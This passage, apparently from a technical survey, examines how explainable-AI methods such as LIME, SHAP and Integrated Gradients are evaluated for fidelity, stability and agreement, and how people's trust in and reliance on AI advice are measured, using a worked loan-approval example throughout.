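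On images, the ranks of four methods, including occlusion and gradient times input, were significantly less scattered than expected by chance in only about 27% of cases. For Kernel SHAP and two other SHAP variants, the measures agreed in a large majority of cases. These figures combine measures of fidelity, stability and complexity, and the complexity measures hardly disagreed, which raises the figures.

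The averages don't show how much a method's rank can depend on the measure used. Eleven of the 20 measures concern fidelity. On images, one method for transformer networks, which combines attention weights with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), ranked first of 17 methods on three of these measures, including ROAD, and last on a fourth. Ordinary LRP ranked first on that fourth measure and between 11th and 16th on the other ten. A researcher who reported only one measure could have presented either method as the best or close to the worst.

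Klein and colleagues recommend using many measures, ranking the methods by each, and reporting the spread along with the average. On that basis they suggest Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines, as a first choice. LIME and Kernel SHAP did poorly on photographs and scans. This approach is better than trusting one measure, but the measures are not independent. At least six of the eleven fidelity measures remove or restore parts of the input, so averaging their ranks would not remove a bias they share. The ranking is also relative, so the top method could still be unfaithful.

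Some of the disagreement between measures arises because the measures are unreliable. Hedström and colleagues cannot check whether a measure captures fidelity, so their framework, MetaQuantus, tests whether the measure behaves consistently. They first add noise too small to change the model's prediction and check whether the measure's scores and rankings stay stable. Then they add enough noise to change the prediction and check whether the scores change too. They average four such results into one number between 0 and 1.

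On ImageNet, pixel flipping, a form of deletion, scored 0.70. Faithfulness correlation, which compares the attributions of random groups of features with the effect of replacing them, scored 0.48. Much of the gap comes from how stable the rankings of explanation methods were under the harmless noise. Pixel flipping kept about 71% of the methods at their original rank, and faithfulness correlation kept about 34%. Randomly shuffling the three methods tested would leave a third of them in place on average, so on this evidence the rankings from faithfulness correlation were close to arbitrary.

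A high MetaQuantus score does not make a measure valid. Sparseness scored 0.64, well above faithfulness correlation, even though it measures how concentrated an explanation is rather than its fidelity.

Noise cannot fully explain the disagreement, though. In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) applied eight measures to attributions that explain a model's uncertainty instead of its prediction, using data on wine quality and handwritten digits. Most of the measures ranked the methods consistently from one sample to the next, but overall the measures agreed little with each other. Some disagreement was to be expected, because the eight measures cover several properties besides fidelity. Still, measures that are consistent individually but disagree with each other fit Shanklin and colleagues' argument that they test different things.

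If that is right, evaluators have to choose a measure based on how the explanation will be used. Shanklin and colleagues examine one case in detail. American lenders must tell refused applicants the main reasons for the refusal, and researchers at Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to select those reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 points equally, 2 to each factor, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the late payments and the inquiries. If the credit-use entry were an error, correcting it alone would remove all 4 points, but the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

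Ranking the reasons by what correcting each one would achieve works in this case but fails when either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting only one then achieves nothing, so neither is named. Shanklin and colleagues leave open which ranking to use, but they do think the purpose of the notice determines the baseline, which should be an applicant who only just qualified.

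## Testing whether explanations repeat and agree with each other

Researchers can compare two explanations without knowing the right one. A conflict between two explanations of the same refusal may mean that at least one is wrong, depending on what caused the difference.

Researchers use "stability", "consistency" and "robustness" loosely for several comparisons. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) uses "stability" for repeated runs on one input, and *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) calls the same property "consistency". Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, use "robustness" for similar explanations of similar inputs. Four comparisons need separating:

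| Comparison | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | The method's random draws | Model, input, method |
| Similar inputs | The input, slightly | Model, method |
| Retrained models | The model, at about equal accuracy | Input, method, predicted class |
| Different methods | The method | Model, input |

Most studies score these comparisons by looking at which features come out on top. If $T_k$ and $T'_k$ are the sets of the $k$ features with the largest attributions in two explanations, ignoring signs, their overlap is

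$$\text{overlap}_k = \frac{|T_k \cap T'_k|}{k}$$

For the refused applicant, the attributions for income, savings and debt were (0.16, 0.25, −0.60) with the zero baseline and (−0.24, 0.05, −0.30) with the average baseline. The top two features are debt and savings with the zero baseline, and debt and income with the average baseline. Only debt appears in both pairs, so the overlap is 1/2, the lowest possible score when picking two of three features. Two random picks of $k$ features out of $d$ overlap by $k/d$ on average, which is 2/3 here.

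Spearman's rank correlation uses the whole ordering. It runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i r_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the difference between feature $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of features. Debt ranks first in both explanations, and income and savings swap places, so $\rho$ = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. Neither score reflects the change in sign of income's attribution.

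### Running the same method twice

Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients with a fixed baseline, layer-wise relevance propagation and Grad-CAM follow a fixed calculation, so the same model and input give the same numbers every time. SmoothGrad is an exception because it adds random noise. LIME and Kernel SHAP estimate their numbers from a new random sample of queries on each run.

When the surrogate cannot match the model exactly, the explanation depends on which combinations of features the run samples. For example, the bank's model adds 0.6 to the probability of refusal if an applicant has a high debt, a past default or both. For an applicant with both, switching the two features on and off gives four combinations, and a linear fit to all four, equally weighted, gives each feature 0.3. A run that missed "default only" would give debt 0.6 and the default nothing, and a run that missed "debt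 only" would do the opposite. No real run would miss one of four combinations, but 30 features have about a billion, and a run with 5,000 queries misses nearly all of them.

*S-LIME* (2021) reports running LIME 100 times on one patient's prediction from a breast cancer dataset, with 1,000 sampled points per run. The top five features varied between runs. More samples reduce the variation, but an analyst cannot easily tell in advance how many are enough, and *BayLIME* (2020) notes that querying the model takes up most of the running time. *Green LIME* (2025) notes that setting a random seed makes every run use the same sample. The explanation then repeats exactly, but it is no more accurate.

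SHAP's attributions also vary with the background sample, the other applicants whose values fill in for absent features. This affects even the loan model. Suppose incomes and debts vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.3, and each run draws 100 applicants. The sample averages then differ slightly from the true averages of 0.5 and 0.3, which shifts the attributions. Debt should rank above income, 0.30 to 0.24, but income would rank first in about 6% of runs.

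On real data the effect can be much larger. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) fixed the model and the input and reran SHAP five times with backgrounds of 100 rows. For one confidently refused loan applicant in a German credit dataset, the top three reasons were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in one run, and savings, checking account status and credit history in another. That case is extreme, as the leading feature on this dataset usually stayed the same. But on a larger credit dataset, with the same type of neural network, the leading feature differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs, and in 32.0% with an improved sampling method. Rankings changed even though the straight-line distance between the attributions looked small throughout, because tiny changes reorder attributions that are nearly equal.

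Hwang and colleagues also tested a popular remedy, which replaces the random background with a few cluster centers. This made repeated runs far more alike, so an auditor who measured only repeatability would have preferred it. But the resulting explanations also differed more from the one computed with the full background. For decision trees on the larger credit dataset, the top three features differed from that explanation by more than a randomized reference level in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for ordinary random sampling.

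### Changing the input slightly

For neighboring inputs, the standard measure is the local Lipschitz ratio, the change in the explanation $\phi$ divided by the change in the input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola search a small region around $x$ for the worst case:

$$L(x) = \max_{x' \text{ near } x}\ \frac{\lVert \phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert}{\lVert x-x'\rVert}$$

In the loan model, the gradient never changes, so its ratio is 0. The attributions have a ratio of 1 with either baseline, because raising debt by 0.01 changes debt's attribution by 0.01. The gradient and both sets of attributions describe the formula correctly, which fits Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's warning that no single value of the ratio is ideal.

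They found large changes for most methods they tried. In one example, a network gave probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307 to two almost indistinguishable photographs of a bull mastiff, yet the gradient maps looked very different. Methods that only query the model were less stable than gradient methods, and LIME was especially sensitive on handwritten digits. But some of LIME's instability may come from its random sampling. Two LIME runs differ even on the same input, and dividing that difference by a tiny distance between inputs gives a huge ratio.

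A large ratio can also reflect a real change in the model's behavior. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients credits only the smaller input. Moving from (1.00, 1.01) to (1.01, 1.00) therefore shifts all the credit from $x_1$ to $x_2$, and the ratio is 100. Shapley values split the credit equally at both points, so their ratio is 0. But the input that limits the output has changed, so Integrated Gradients, though less stable here, would be more useful to an engineer who wants to know which input to raise.

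Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore argue that how stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. Someone debugging a model may want the explanation to show every quirk, while someone studying the phenomenon behind the data needs explanations at least as stable as the model, and perhaps more stable. Averaging can provide the extra stability. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that for SmoothGrad and a continuous version of LIME, the ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the input cannot exceed $G/(2\sigma)$, where $G$ bounds the model's gradient and $\sigma$ is the spread of the noise. Doubling the spread halves the bound, but the explanation then describes a wider area and is less specific to the particular input.

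These searches look for accidental weaknesses, though an attacker can run the same search on purpose.

### Retraining the model

Many different models can fit the same data almost equally well, which researchers call the Rashomon effect. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in their random starting weights, the order of the training data, or the neurons randomly switched off during training. They compared the top features of pairs of networks that had similar accuracy and predicted the same class. On tabular data, changing the starting weights generally reduced the overlap most. On images, the effects of the three sources of randomness differed less.

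Switching to another type of model appears to change explanations more. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained four kinds of tree-based model and a logistic regression on 24 datasets and compared their SHAP values wherever all five made the same prediction. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation was below 0.5. The correlation averaged 0.676 between two tree models and 0.415 between a tree model and the regression. For defendants whom two models both rated likely to reoffend, the most influential factor was prior convictions in one model and age in the other.

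Thackshanaramana attributes the gap to the type of model alone, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Two copies of XGBoost, a tree-based model, agreed perfectly when trained with different random seeds, but they were probably the same model, because XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling. The study also used one SHAP algorithm for the trees and another for the regression. When it used LIME for both, on five datasets, the gap shrank from 0.261 to 0.078. Thackshanaramana says this is because LIME's linear fits hide some of the difference between models, but part of the original gap may also have come from using two SHAP algorithms.

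Two models can reach the same decision by different calculations, and a faithful explanation method has to report the difference, so this kind of disagreement doesn't count against the method. It still matters to the person, because the reason they are given depends on someone else's choice of model. Advice based on one model can also fail under another. If the bank retrains its model and the coefficient on debt becomes −1.1, the applicant who followed the advice to cut debt to 0.41 scores 0.16 + 0.25 − 0.451 = −0.041, and the bank refuses again.

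### Several valid counterfactuals for one person

Counterfactuals can differ even when the model and the input are fixed. In the loan model, every combination of income, savings and debt with a score of 0 is a valid counterfactual for the refused applicant. "Cut your debt" and "raise your savings" are both correct advice, but they change different features, so their overlap is 0. With a more complicated decision boundary, a search that starts from a random point may return a different counterfactual on each run.

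Low agreement is therefore not a reliable sign of error here, and applicants may benefit more from several options than from one. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) describes disagreement between explanations as a possible source of useful diversity, but also as a way for a dishonest practitioner to choose whichever explanation makes an unfair decision look reasonable. If a bank always gave the savings advice, its explanations would be true, but applicants might never learn how heavily it weighs debt.

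### The disagreement problem

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, gave the conflict between methods its name. They interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen methods conflict over the same prediction. Almost all of them thought the raw attribution values were not comparable between methods. They looked at which features came out on top, in what order and with which sign, and Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. Applied to the refused applicant's zero-baseline and average-baseline attributions, with all three features counted as "top", the measures give:

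| Measure | What it counts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Shared top features | 1 |
| Sign agreement | Shared top features with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | Shared top features at the same rank | 1/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Shared top features with the same rank and sign | 1/3 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features in the same relative order | 2/3 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the whole ranking | 0.5 |

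Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods, using enough samples that random variation could explain little of the disagreement. On a neural network that predicted defendants' risk scores, the plain gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly. The same split appears on the loan model, where the first pair gives the coefficients and the second multiplies them by the applicant's values.

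Feature agreement on that network was somewhat higher than most of the other scores, but it could not fall below 0.6 because any two lists of the top five out of seven features share at least three. On news articles, which have far more features, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored whole segments of the image, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

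A separate group of 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. When they saw a conflict, they chose Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the times it was an option and gradient times input 7.0%. Common reasons were the method's theory or reputation (33%), a match with their own intuition (32%), and a belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). Choosing an explanation because it matches intuition favors plausibility over fidelity. Krishna and colleagues' most quoted result, that 86% resolved conflicts by arbitrary rules or didn't know how, is based on 14 people, of whom seven had personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and two tried to measure fidelity.

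Later work has mostly looked for the causes of disagreement. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) points out that the same method can give conflicting explanations when its settings change, for example when an analyst covers larger patches of an image. *GRANITE* (2026) traces conflicts to how methods fill in missing features and how they credit features that act together, and looks for groups of inputs on which the methods agree. Sarpong and Commey call the question of which explanation is correct "usually ill-posed", because the methods rest on different mathematical assumptions.

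*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model itself to increase agreement between explanation methods. This may make the model easier to explain, but it also makes agreement weaker evidence that the explanations are right, because the training would produce agreement even if they were wrong.

Which model looks most stable can depend on the explanation method. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, compared the saliency maps of three chest X-ray networks before and after a second phase of training, using 2,430 images that every network classified correctly both times. They measured stability as the highlighted area shared by the two maps divided by the total highlighted area. InceptionV3 was the most stable network with LayerCAM, a finer-grained relative of Grad-CAM, scoring 0.777 against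 0.699 for DenseNet201. DenseNet201 was the most stable with Grad-CAM++, another variant, scoring 0.690 against 0.643 for InceptionV3. Elangovan and Ting call this a complete reversal, although the third network came last with both methods. A developer could still have reported only the method that favored its product.

### Must explanations be consistent before anyone trusts them?

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, argue that explanations must repeat and agree with each other. Because the true explanation is usually unknown, they see consistency as the only generally available way to increase trust. Their reasoning comes from experimental science, where a result is more credible if several instruments with different weaknesses all produce it.

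An explanation method must first be consistent in itself. Let $z$ be an input together with the model's output, and let $d'$ and $d$ measure the distance between two cases and between two explanations. For tolerances that depend on the context,

$$d'(z_i,z_j)<\varepsilon \Rightarrow d(\phi(z_i),\phi(z_j))<\delta$$

$$d'(z_i,z_j)>\varepsilon' \Rightarrow d(\phi(z_i),\phi(z_j))>\delta'$$

An explanation method must give similar explanations for similar cases and different ones for clearly different cases. The same applies to similar and different models. Agreement between methods counts in an explanation's favor only after each method has met these conditions on its own.

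Schuster and Boge accept that methods should differ when they answer different questions, and they compare only methods with the same goal. However, their examples of goals, such as explaining an individual decision, are too broad. The gradient and both sets of attributions all explain the bank's individual decision, and they conflict over income without any of them being wrong. A narrower goal, such as dividing up the score relative to an applicant with zeros throughout, removes the conflict. But Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and Shapley values then give identical numbers for the loan model because they reduce to the same calculation, so their agreement is hardly independent confirmation. Agreement is most informative when methods answer the same question with different calculations. Elangovan and Ting do not require methods to agree, but they argue that anyone who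 claims an explanation is stable should name the method.

Another reply is that a constant explanation is perfectly stable and useless. If the bank gave every applicant the explanation "debt", it would stay the same after any rerun, small change to the file or retraining. Schuster and Boge's second condition rules out such explanations, but it also rules out the gradient of the loan model, which is (0.8, 0.5, −1.0) for everyone and exactly right. They allow exceptions where different cases should get the same explanation. Here the exception would have to cover every pair of applicants, and an analyst could justify it only by already knowing that the model is linear.

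Some useless methods also meet the conditions on inputs. An edge detector does, because its outlines change with the photograph. It fails only the condition that different models need different explanations, which Adebayo and colleagues checked with their randomization tests. Schuster and Boge cite those tests as showing that most saliency maps fail, but this overstates the results, since plain gradients and Grad-CAM did respond to the randomization.

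The sign-reversed gradient, which can pass the randomization tests, would also pass all the conditions for a single method. Comparing it with other methods has the advantage that it would expose the error, provided the other methods don't share it. The studies Schuster and Boge cite show that inconsistency damages trust. Schuster and Boge acknowledge that consistency alone does not ensure correctness, and they leave it to future benchmarks with known answers to measure how often consistent explanations are also correct.

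## How trust and reliance are measured

Schuster and Boge want explanations to increase trust, but higher trust is only good if the model is trustworthy. LIME showed that the newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting", which gave people a good reason to stop trusting the classifier. If success means higher trust, LIME's explanation failed, and a reassuring but false one would have succeeded.

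In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) argue that people should trust a system as much as it deserves and actively distrust a bad one. Testing whether they do requires distinguishing several terms that researchers often confuse.

Trustworthiness is a property of the system and includes how well it performs and whether its makers built it to serve the user. Trust is the user's expectation that the system will help when the outcome is uncertain and the user has something to lose. Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's trustworthiness. Reliance means following the system's advice. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, under-reliance is rejecting correct advice, and appropriate reliance avoids both.

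Trust, trustworthiness and reliance can each change without the others. Suppose a loan officer makes the final decision on each file after seeing a model's advice. If a recession makes the model less accurate and nobody tells the officer, trustworthiness falls while trust stays the same. With a long queue, the officer may follow the model despite doubting it, and may also overrule a trusted model on a particular file. Over-reliance and under-reliance can rise together if the officer starts accepting more of the model's wrong advice and rejecting more of its correct advice.

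Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) had little trust in AI systems because of invented facts and shallow reasoning, but still relied on them heavily. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, trust ratings had a correlation of 0.425 with following the advice, so they accounted for about 18% of the variation. The experiment compared three groups that saw different explanations or none. Groups that trusted the system more also followed it more, but within each group, people who trusted it more tended to follow it less. In one group, this negative correlation was small enough to be chance.

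### Questionnaires

The most common trust questionnaire is a 12-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automated systems. People rate statements such as "I am confident in the AI" from 1 to 7. Seven statements express trust and five express distrust, and the original scoring reverses the distrust items and averages all twelve.

Scharowski and colleagues tested this scale on 1,485 people, who watched videos of a self-driving car and a chatbot. One of the two behaved well and the other badly (the bad chatbot claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000). A single scale from distrust to trust fitted the answers poorly. Two separate scales fitted better, although one measure of fit still missed the study's target. Trust and distrust correlated at −0.70, so they were closely related but not exact opposites. Scharowski and colleagues recommend scoring them separately.

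McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, judged the 12-item scale valid for AI and developed a short form. According to the review *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), the short form has three items and predicts people's intention to rely on a system, which is self-reported and not a measure of actual reliance. A different questionnaire with nearly the same name has 19 items. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a guide to such scales, lists its five parts as reliability, familiarity, trust, understanding and the developers' intentions. Two studies that report "trust in automation" may therefore have measured different things.

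A perfect score on a trust questionnaire can mean that the respondent overestimates the model. One scale, reprinted in *Features of Explainability* (2022), includes the statement "I can count on it to be correct all the time", and anyone who understands an imperfect model should disagree with that.

Researchers can look for calibrated trust by having people rate a better and a worse model. Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025) did this in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, using descriptions of two models. The first scored 99% on one accuracy test but 80% on another, a sign that it had memorized examples. The second scored 95% and 90%, so people with well-calibrated trust should trust it more. Newen and colleagues chose this comparison because they considered it practically impossible to verify that trust exactly matches trustworthiness. However, people can rank the models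 correctly while trusting both far too much.

Other questionnaires have users rate the explanation instead of the system. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known one, the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, in *Metrics for Explainable AI*. They define satisfaction as how well users feel they understand the system. Users rate statements about whether the explanation has enough detail, seems complete and is useful for their goals.

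In a test of whether the scale could tell good explanations from bad ones, eight volunteers rated explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. Good explanations averaged 42.75 points and bad ones 30.00, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and errors, so the test was easy and doesn't show that users would notice a fluent explanation that misdescribes the model. A satisfaction score is therefore closer to a measure of an explanation's plausibility than of its fidelity to the model.

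### Counting what people do

The simplest behavioral measure is the agreement fraction, the share of final decisions that match the AI's advice. It includes cases in which the person would have made the same decision without the advice. The switch fraction avoids this by measuring how often people change to the AI's answer when they initially disagreed with it. Neither measure depends on whether the advice was right.

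When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far people move toward the advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}|}{|\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}|}$$

If a loan officer first puts an applicant's risk of default at 20%, sees the model's estimate of 60% and settles on 30%, the officer has moved 10 of the 40 percentage points toward the model's estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.25. A weight of 0 means that the officer ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 usually means full acceptance. Moving closer to the model's estimate raises the weight even if that estimate is bad.

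Another approach tests understanding by asking people to predict the model's output on new inputs. Hoffman and colleagues distinguish a user's understanding of the system, which they call a mental model, from satisfaction, because people can wrongly feel that they understand something. Prediction scores need the same baseline as a surrogate's agreement, because someone who always predicts "approve" for the bank's model is right about 64% of the time. Even a perfect score doesn't guarantee appropriate reliance, because an officer could predict every one of the model's decisions without knowing which are mistakes.

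### Deciding twice

To measure how advice changes a decision, researchers need to know what the person would have decided without it. In the usual method, the participant decides alone, sees the advice (with or without an explanation), and then decides again.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) built two measures on this design in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases in which the person was wrong at first and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers cases in which the person was right at first and the advice was wrong:

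$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{wrong first decisions corrected after right advice}}{\text{wrong first decisions that met right advice}}$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{right first decisions kept despite wrong advice}}{\text{right first decisions that met wrong advice}}$$

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a person who always tells right advice from wrong scores 1 on both. The measures leave out cases in which the person's first decision matches the AI's advice. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also points out, nobody can tell in those cases whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment.

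In their own experiment, 199 participants judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and one group also saw words highlighted by LIME. Average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without the highlights and 4.40 with them, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have revealed that RAIR rose from 29.6% to 38.9%. RSR barely changed, from 71.9% to 69.5%.

The two measures need to be read together. Schemmer and colleagues took the RSR of 71.9% as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice. But without highlights, participants switched to right advice in 29.6% of cases and to wrong advice in 28.1%, so they mostly kept their first answer whether the advice was right or wrong. With highlights, the two rates were 38.9% and 30.5%, which suggests a modest ability to tell right advice from wrong.

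Participants who decide before seeing the model's advice may also stick to their first answer, which Schemmer and colleagues suggest as a reason for the low RAIR. Earlier research found that deciding first may reduce over-reliance. An officer who sees the model's advice as soon as they open the file may therefore follow it more often than a participant in such an experiment.

### When more correct decisions hide worse judgment

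Suppose the loan officer reviews a set of files with and without explanations. In 25 of them, the officer's first decision is wrong and the model is right. In another 10, the first decision is right and the model is wrong.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected after right advice | 15 of 25 | 20 of 25 |
| Right decisions kept despite wrong advice | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
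| RAIR | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| RSR | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Correct final decisions | 22 of 35 | 24 of 35 |
| Switches to the model's answer | 18 of 35 | 26 of 35 |

The explanations raise the number of correct decisions from 22 to 24, but the officer now resists only 40% of the wrong advice, down from 70%. The gain depends on the share of files with wrong advice. If there were 20 such files instead of 10, the same rates would give 29 correct decisions without explanations and 28 with them.

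Accepting all the advice without reading it would get 25 of the 35 right, more than the officer gets in either condition. Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone, so the officer's reliance is not appropriate with or without explanations.

The example also shows a contradiction that Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. When shown explanations, the officer makes six errors by following wrong advice and five by rejecting correct advice, so over-reliance looks like the bigger problem. Yet the officer would do better by following the model every time, which suggests under-reliance.

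Signal detection theory, which *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies to advice, resolves this by separating the ability to tell right advice from wrong from a general readiness to accept advice. Let $H$ be the share of right advice that the officer accepts, $F$ the share of wrong advice accepted, and $\Phi^{-1}$ the function that converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve:

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(F)\right]$$

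A higher $d'$ means better discrimination, and a negative $c$ means a tendency to accept. Here $H$ rises from 0.6 to 0.8 and $F$ from 0.3 to 0.6, so $d'$ falls from 0.78 to 0.59 while $c$ moves from 0.14 to −0.55. The explanations made the officer more likely to accept and worse at discriminating. The number of correct decisions still rose because the model was right in most of the disagreements.

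Guo and colleagues divide the lost performance in a similar way. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. If the officer could in principle judge every file correctly, the best possible score would be 35. An officer who accepts the model's answer 18 times, as happens without explanations, could score at most 28, by accepting only right advice. The reliance loss is therefore 7 decisions, and the discrimination loss is the remaining 6, from 28 down to 22. With explanations and 26 acceptances, the best possible score is 34, so the reliance loss shrinks to 1 and the discrimination loss grows to 10. (Guo and colleagues then divide each loss by the most that an ideal decision-maker could gain from combining the two sources.)

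Guo and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment with law school admission questions and found that participants followed the AI too often, but that this hurt their performance only slightly. Most of the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions. Making users more skeptical in general would therefore have addressed the smaller problem.

Overall scores can rise in real experiments too without evidence of better discrimination. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but there was no evidence that participants got better at telling right advice from wrong. Trade-offs between RAIR and RSR occur in both directions. Explanations with examples went with higher RAIR and lower RSR in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*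 (2024), while explanations shown with confidence scores went with lower RAIR and higher RSR in *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)*.

### Three views of appropriate reliance

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behavior, and found three competing views of what it is. Ten studies took the traditional view, which compares only the advice and the final decision. Ten took the appropriateness view of Schemmer and colleagues, and two took the dominance view, which considers whether the technology's influence helped or harmed the decision. The views label the same eight cases differently:

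| First decision | Advice | Final decision | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
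| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

A person who corrects an error after good advice shows appropriate reliance on the first two views and "beneficial over-reliance" on the third.

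These differences change the numbers a study reports. Suppose the loan officer also handles 65 files on which the officer's first decision and the model agree, 50 of them right and 15 wrong, and never changes these decisions. On the traditional view, the officer follows wrong advice in 18 of 25 cases without explanations and 21 of 25 with them, so over-reliance rises from 72% to 84%. The appropriateness view counts only the 10 cases in which the officer was initially right. The officer follows wrong advice in 3 of these without explanations and 6 with them, so over-reliance rises from 30% to 60%. A formula that Raees and Papangelis list divides the same 3 and 6 errors by all 35 initial disagreements, which gives 9% and 17%. All three calculations describe the same behavior, so a reader cannot compare two studies' over-reliance rates without checking what each study divided by.

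The choice of participants and AI systems also limits comparison. In 20 of the 22 studies, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, and about half of the studies listed this as a limitation. Lay people often lack the knowledge to catch an error. In the hotel review experiment, they were right only about 55% of the time on their own, so many of their correct first answers were probably guesses. Giving up a correct guess is different from a doctor abandoning a sound diagnosis. Seven studies used simulated AI, which lets researchers control when the advice is wrong, but the errors may not resemble those of a real model.

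Reliance also depends on whether participants learn the correct answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied this with chatbots in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed an always-right assistant 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the always-right assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48%. Schemmer and colleagues gave feedback only on two practice reviews. Loan officers get partial feedback, because the bank eventually learns which approved applicants default but never learns which refused applicants would have repaid.

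Mangold, Zietz and colleagues (2025) found a similar lack of standardization and validation across 65 user studies in *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems*. For yes/no decisions made in two steps, researchers could easily solve part of the problem by publishing how often each of the eight cases in the table occurred. Readers could then calculate the switch fraction, RAIR, RSR and every version of over-reliance themselves.

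## What user studies found about the different explanation types

Single experiments on explanations are often small and contradict each other, so it makes sense to start with research that pools them. Haag combined 33 experiments from 27 articles in which people solved classification tasks and each decision was either right or wrong. To compare results from different tasks, Haag divided the gap between two groups' average scores by the typical spread $s$ of individual scores:

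$$g = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{s}$$

People who received AI advice with an explanation did better than people who worked alone, by 0.52 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76; 4,589 participants). That figure includes the benefit of the advice itself. Adding an explanation improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations over AI advice alone (0.01 to 0.16; 7,706 participants). If loan officers' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, advice with an explanation would raise their average accuracy by about 5 points compared with working alone, and adding an explanation to advice they already had would raise it by about 1.

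Even a gain of 1 point may be an overestimate, because experiments with a higher risk of bias found larger gains. Haag rated each experiment's risk of bias, looking for problems such as undocumented random assignment or the removal of participants afterward. The gain from explanations was 0.05 in low-risk experiments (statistically indistinguishable from zero), 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk experiments. Leaving out the high-risk experiments reduced the overall gain to 0.07, with an interval that just includes zero (−0.01 to 0.15). The ratings were fairly lenient, since an experiment without a published analysis plan could still count as low risk.

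Haag also compared the gains for three types of explanation:

| Explanation type | Gain over AI advice alone | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
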